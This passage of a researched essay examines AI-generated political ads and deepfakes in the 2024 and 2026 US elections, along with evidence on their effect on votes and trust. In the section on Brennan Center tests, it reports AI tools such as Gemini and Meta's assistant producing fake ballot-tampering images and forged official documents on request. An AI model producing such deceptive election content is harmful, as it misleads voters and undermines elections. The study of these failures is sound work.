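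Paid advertising has changed far more since 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, identified at least 164 ads for the 2026 midterms that advertisers had made or enhanced with AI, at a cost of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220 such ads, which cost $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

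Spending to promote AI-generated political ads in the 2026 midterms reached $187 million by the latest total, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Deck (2026) reported the figure nine days after the vote in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, drawing on an article by the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the 2026 ads. The comparison implies that identified spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle was about $60,000, so AI content in the presidential race spread almost entirely without paid promotion.

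The exact ratio is unreliable because both totals are probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing. Its co-director, Michael Franz, said in the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that "we miss less obvious uses of AI." Disclaimers are not much help, since more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Some AI-made ads are plainly deepfakes, including one that showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but others may use AI only to enhance a picture.

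Deceptive pictures also remain easy to make. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. All of them produced convincing false election content, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The results included a scene of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. A tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail when the researchers requested a scene of ballot tampering, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request.

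The center repeated its image tests in October. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's assistant now produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had become stricter and answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. The tests did not measure how many such pictures reached voters.

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI images on social media during the midterms. The USC team relied on a chatbot to spot fakes in 2024, but researchers attempting a midterm count may not be able to do the same. When Ahmed and colleagues showed chatbots election images they had made with AI, most of the chatbots failed to recognize the images as AI-made, even when the same chatbot had generated them.

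## Whether deepfakes changed beliefs or votes

Nobody appears to have measured how many Americans believed a deepfake in 2024 or traced any changed vote to one, so people who conclude that deepfakes did not affect the result are relying on indirect evidence. The most widely quoted evidence is statements by officials, but most of those statements concern the security of the vote count rather than what voters believed.

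### What officials ruled out

On October 2, 2024, Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said malicious actors "could not have an impact at scale" that would materially affect the election, referring to the systems that record and count votes (Fortune, 2024). On the eve of the election, she said her agency had seen no activity that could affect the outcome, but she called the amount of foreign disinformation "unprecedented," according to The Jerusalem Post. The day after the election, CISA (2024) said it had "no evidence of any malicious activity that had a material impact" on election infrastructure. Secure infrastructure does not rule out an effect on votes, because a voter who changes sides because of a fake still casts a valid ballot, which the system counts correctly.

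The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) judged in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. Its *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) predicted more foreign activity before election day, some of it made with AI. Both updates describe the activity of foreign operatives, which is easier for an intelligence agency to observe than the effect on American voters.

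The agencies do not try to measure that effect. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) states that they do not analyze US public opinion and had not assessed whether foreign activity affected the outcome. It defines "interference" as an attack on technical aspects of the election, such as registration, vote counting or the reporting of results, and counts propaganda aimed at voters only as "influence."

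They finished an equivalent assessment of the 2024 election on January 21, 2025, but had not released it by July 2026, when House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the law required publication within 60 days of the end of the election cycle. According to anonymous sources cited by Matishak (2026) in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, the agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered, and concluded that Russia ran the most significant influence campaign, in support of Trump. If the agencies kept their 2020 definition of interference, the first finding means only that they found no evidence that a foreign state successfully tampered with the voting. An assessment of foreign threats would also be unlikely to cover the posts by Musk and Trump, who are Americans.

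### Why researchers doubt a large effect

The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* accepted that deepfakes had probably fooled some people, but reported no evidence of a widespread effect that changed results. It credited public skepticism and quick corrections for limiting their effect. One of its two main examples, the Bucks County ballot video, was probably staged without AI, so its quick debunking is evidence about false videos in general.

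Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places (Tuquero, 2024). He thought misinformation of that kind was unlikely to have decided the presidential race. He also thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between partisans, which can happen without anyone changing sides.

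In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest argument for a small effect. They start from how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, yet political advertising usually has very little effect in field experiments. In one analysis they cite, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. The average effect in Kalla and Broockman's nine new experiments was also zero.

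Simon and Altay cite two larger studies that also found little or no effect. An eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters produced small differences in turnout. When researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in how people felt about the candidates.

These experiments are the best reason to expect a small effect, because to have a large one, a deepfake would have to be far more persuasive than the material that professional campaigns pay to test and distribute. That remains possible, since a fake recording may look like proof of a scandal, while voters know that an ad is trying to sell them a candidate. An average effect of zero could also hide a rare message that works.

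### The review of 78 cases

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked what AI had made possible that people could not already do. They examined all 78 cases in a WIRED magazine database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in 39. Some of these were jokes or chatbot errors, and in 19 cases campaigns or supporters seemed only to want better campaign material. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

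Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each of the 39 deceptive cases, making something similar with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A human impressionist could have recorded the Biden robocall, and Trump's supporters could have handed out "Swifties for Trump" shirts at a rally and photographed people wearing them. One of the supposed AI videos in the database starred a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited the News Literacy Project, an education group, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in its collection of misinformation about the US election.

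Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI had little effect because the supply of falsehoods was never the main limit on misinformation. People look for claims that fit what they already think, and are less skeptical when they find them. A crude fake can therefore fool a friendly audience more easily than a perfect one can fool a hostile audience. Additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to close races in polarized countries where both parties already reach voters well, which fairly describes the United States in 2024.

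The argument is convincing for scandals and insults but weaker for lies about how to vote, because a Harris supporter can believe a message giving the wrong election date without any sympathy for Trump. It is also better at explaining why fakes rarely convert opponents than whether they make supporters more likely to vote.

The database also includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many entries, and mention another worldwide list with 133. The number missing is probably much larger than that comparison suggests, since the Northwestern researchers kept 231 deepfakes from American politics alone, though they counted single images that WIRED might have grouped into one case. Half the known cases were harmless, but the share among all cases could be different.

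Low costs could also matter more when someone makes many fakes. Without AI, a thousand different fake recordings at $300 each would cost $300,000, whereas the magician who made the Biden recording told reporters it had cost him $1, according to Tuquero. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that getting people to see misinformation is the expensive part, and AI does not make that cheaper.

That reply may be too confident. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers and political consultants. They concluded that AI was useful for translating propaganda and for rewording a message many times so that neither people nor software recognized the posts as coordinated. Accounts that avoid detection stay online longer, so AI can help with distribution too. But most of this work involves text, not deepfakes, and the interviews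 were not about the US election. They also heard that deceptive deepfakes of candidates had been rarer than expected.

### Experiments on belief and persuasion

In an experiment, researchers can at least make sure that people see the fake. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with a professional actor to make deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal. In the fall of 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic primary. Some groups were also shown the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a written story or a comic impersonation. Others were shown an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

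The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people exposed to them, and the audio deceived 44 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video also made people dislike Warren more, but not significantly more than the attack ad did. In an early version of the paper, covered by Nieman Lab, the video lowered her rating by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with seeing no fake.

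These results support the claim that deepfakes add little to older kinds of lying. Deepfakes may still do harm, because more than two in five people believed the scandal in every format. Viewers also had more trouble spotting fakes that were not sensational, though such fakes give voters less reason to change their minds. In a second task, only 21 percent identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about taxes, whereas 89 percent identified one in which Trump announced his resignation.

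Later experiments disagree about whether deepfake videos are more harmful than text. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Gillian Murphy and colleagues had a first-year student make political deepfakes with easily available online tools, then compared them with text and audio versions among 443 people. The videos planted false memories of fictitious events, but may not have done so more effectively than plain text, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while the text-only versions did not. Journalists' fact-checks could reduce the harm.

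An experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands found that deepfake videos hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake, according to PsyPost. This lends some support to Farid's suspicion that the cloned voice in the Harris video could have had an effect without fooling anyone.

The researchers ran this last experiment in 2021 and the Warren one in 2020. Fakes had become more realistic by 2024, which is a reason to expect more deception than the experiments measured. However, lowering a candidate's survey rating is much easier than changing a vote, particularly in a race between two people as familiar as Harris and Trump. A voter could rate Harris 4.5 points lower and still greatly prefer her.

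Deepfakes could also backfire if voters punished the campaigns that used them. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested this by telling people about deceptive uses of AI, without showing them any deepfakes. In their largest experiment, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents either read that one party's candidates had deceived voters with AI or read nothing. Readers disapproved of the deception, but their opinion of the party did not drop significantly, even when it was the party they opposed. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, reading about such deception raised support for an immediate halt to AI development from 29 to 38 percent. People seem more willing to blame the technology than the politicians who use it, so campaigns caught using deepfakes would probably lose little support.

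### How many votes would have had to change

Trump won Pennsylvania by 120,266 votes, Michigan by 80,103 and Wisconsin by 29,397, for a total of 229,766. Winning all three states would have given Harris exactly the 270 electoral votes she needed. She would have won them if 60,134 Trump voters in Pennsylvania, 40,052 in Michigan and 14,699 in Wisconsin, or 114,885 in all, had voted for her instead. These numbers are just over half of each margin because each switched vote narrows the margin by two.

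To decide the election, deepfakes would have had to switch about 115,000 votes in those states from Harris to Trump, or keep about 230,000 Harris supporters from voting.

If a million voters in the three states had seen a particular fake, about 11.5 percent of them would have had to switch for it to decide the election, far more than any of the evidence on persuasion suggests. If only half of the million had been Harris supporters, 23 percent of those supporters would have had to switch. And if 42 percent of those supporters had believed the fake, as in the Warren experiment, more than half of the believers would have had to switch.

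The share of viewers who would have had to switch their votes to change the result is much smaller if the audience was larger. About 16 million people voted in the three states, roughly a tenth of all voters nationwide. If all of them had seen at least one deepfake, only 0.7 percent would have had to switch. Musk's post had 123 million views, and if a tenth of those views had each come from a different voter in these states, the required share would be 0.9 percent. The real audience was much smaller than the view count suggests, and Musk's followers probably included fewer Harris supporters than the electorate did. Still, the arithmetic alone cannot rule out a decisive effect from all the fakes together. The case against such an effect depends on the field experiments, in which even large campaigns moved few votes or none.

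Most of the numbers needed to estimate the effect on votes are unknown. Platforms have not published how many voters in each swing state saw the best-known fakes, and nobody knows how many of those viewers supported Harris, believed what they saw, or still remembered it in November. An estimate would also have to subtract the votes that Trump lost to fakes attacking him or to Swift's endorsement of Harris.

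An effect large enough to decide the election could have been too small for ordinary research to detect. To reliably detect a shift of 0.7 percentage points, an experiment would need about 80,000 people in each of two groups, but the deepfake experiments each had between 443 and 5,724 participants in total. Researchers have found no evidence of a decisive effect, but they probably would have found none even if there had been one. A better argument against a decisive effect is that deepfakes would have had to outperform nearly every other form of political persuasion that researchers have tested.

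### Real pictures dismissed as fake

Politicians can also use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss unfavorable evidence as AI-generated. Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated the crowd in pictures of Harris's August 7, 2024, rally near Detroit. PolitiFact found that other images of the event corroborated the crowd. Trump had earlier falsely claimed that a video montage of his own gaffes was AI-generated. In September, Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had written offensive comments on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible," Tuquero reported.

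The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Brookings explained that as people learn more about convincing fakes, false claims that real evidence is fake become more plausible. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported several studies in which politicians gained support by falsely denying real scandals. The tactic worked for both parties, but people believed the denials less when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report.

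Robinson's case fits those conditions better than Trump's, since the evidence against Robinson was text. He still lost by almost 15 points, though nobody can tell whether he would have done worse without the excuse. Trump was attacking an opponent's success rather than defending himself against a scandal. Thousands of people had also been at the rally. His claim about the crowd may have appealed to supporters who already doubted Harris's popularity, but no one seems to have measured how many believed it.

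Voters also reject real evidence without prompting from a politician. In the second task run by Barari and colleagues, participants saw genuine footage of Barack Obama telling Russia's president that he would have more flexibility after his election. Half of the Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20 percent of the Democrats did. Republicans were also more likely to accept a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, by 81 percent to 58 percent. Republicans and Democrats were more divided over the real videos than over the deepfakes.

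### Confidence in the election

Fakes might also make people trust elections less. For *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Labarre and Christoffersen surveyed 1,003 American adults during the 2024 election and 1,059 afterward. In both surveys, people who said they had more often seen campaign material they suspected was synthetic were less confident in the election.

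That does not show that AI material lowered their confidence. The surveys measured suspicion, and the reactions to the Obama footage suggest that people often suspect real material. The distrust may have come first, because someone who already thinks elections are rigged may be quicker to suspect fakes. A third factor, such as following commentators who call both the news and the vote count fraudulent, could explain both answers. Each survey recorded suspicion and confidence at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

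Jungherr and colleagues avoided these problems by randomly assigning who read about deceptive AI. Reading about it did not significantly change how fair people thought elections were. But participants read only a short description, and months of seeing suspicious videos might have a larger effect.

The share of voters who thought the election had been run well rose from 59 percent in 2020 to 88 percent in 2024, according to the R Street Institute, mostly because Republicans regained faith in the process after Trump won. That effect was much larger than any loss of confidence AI may have caused.
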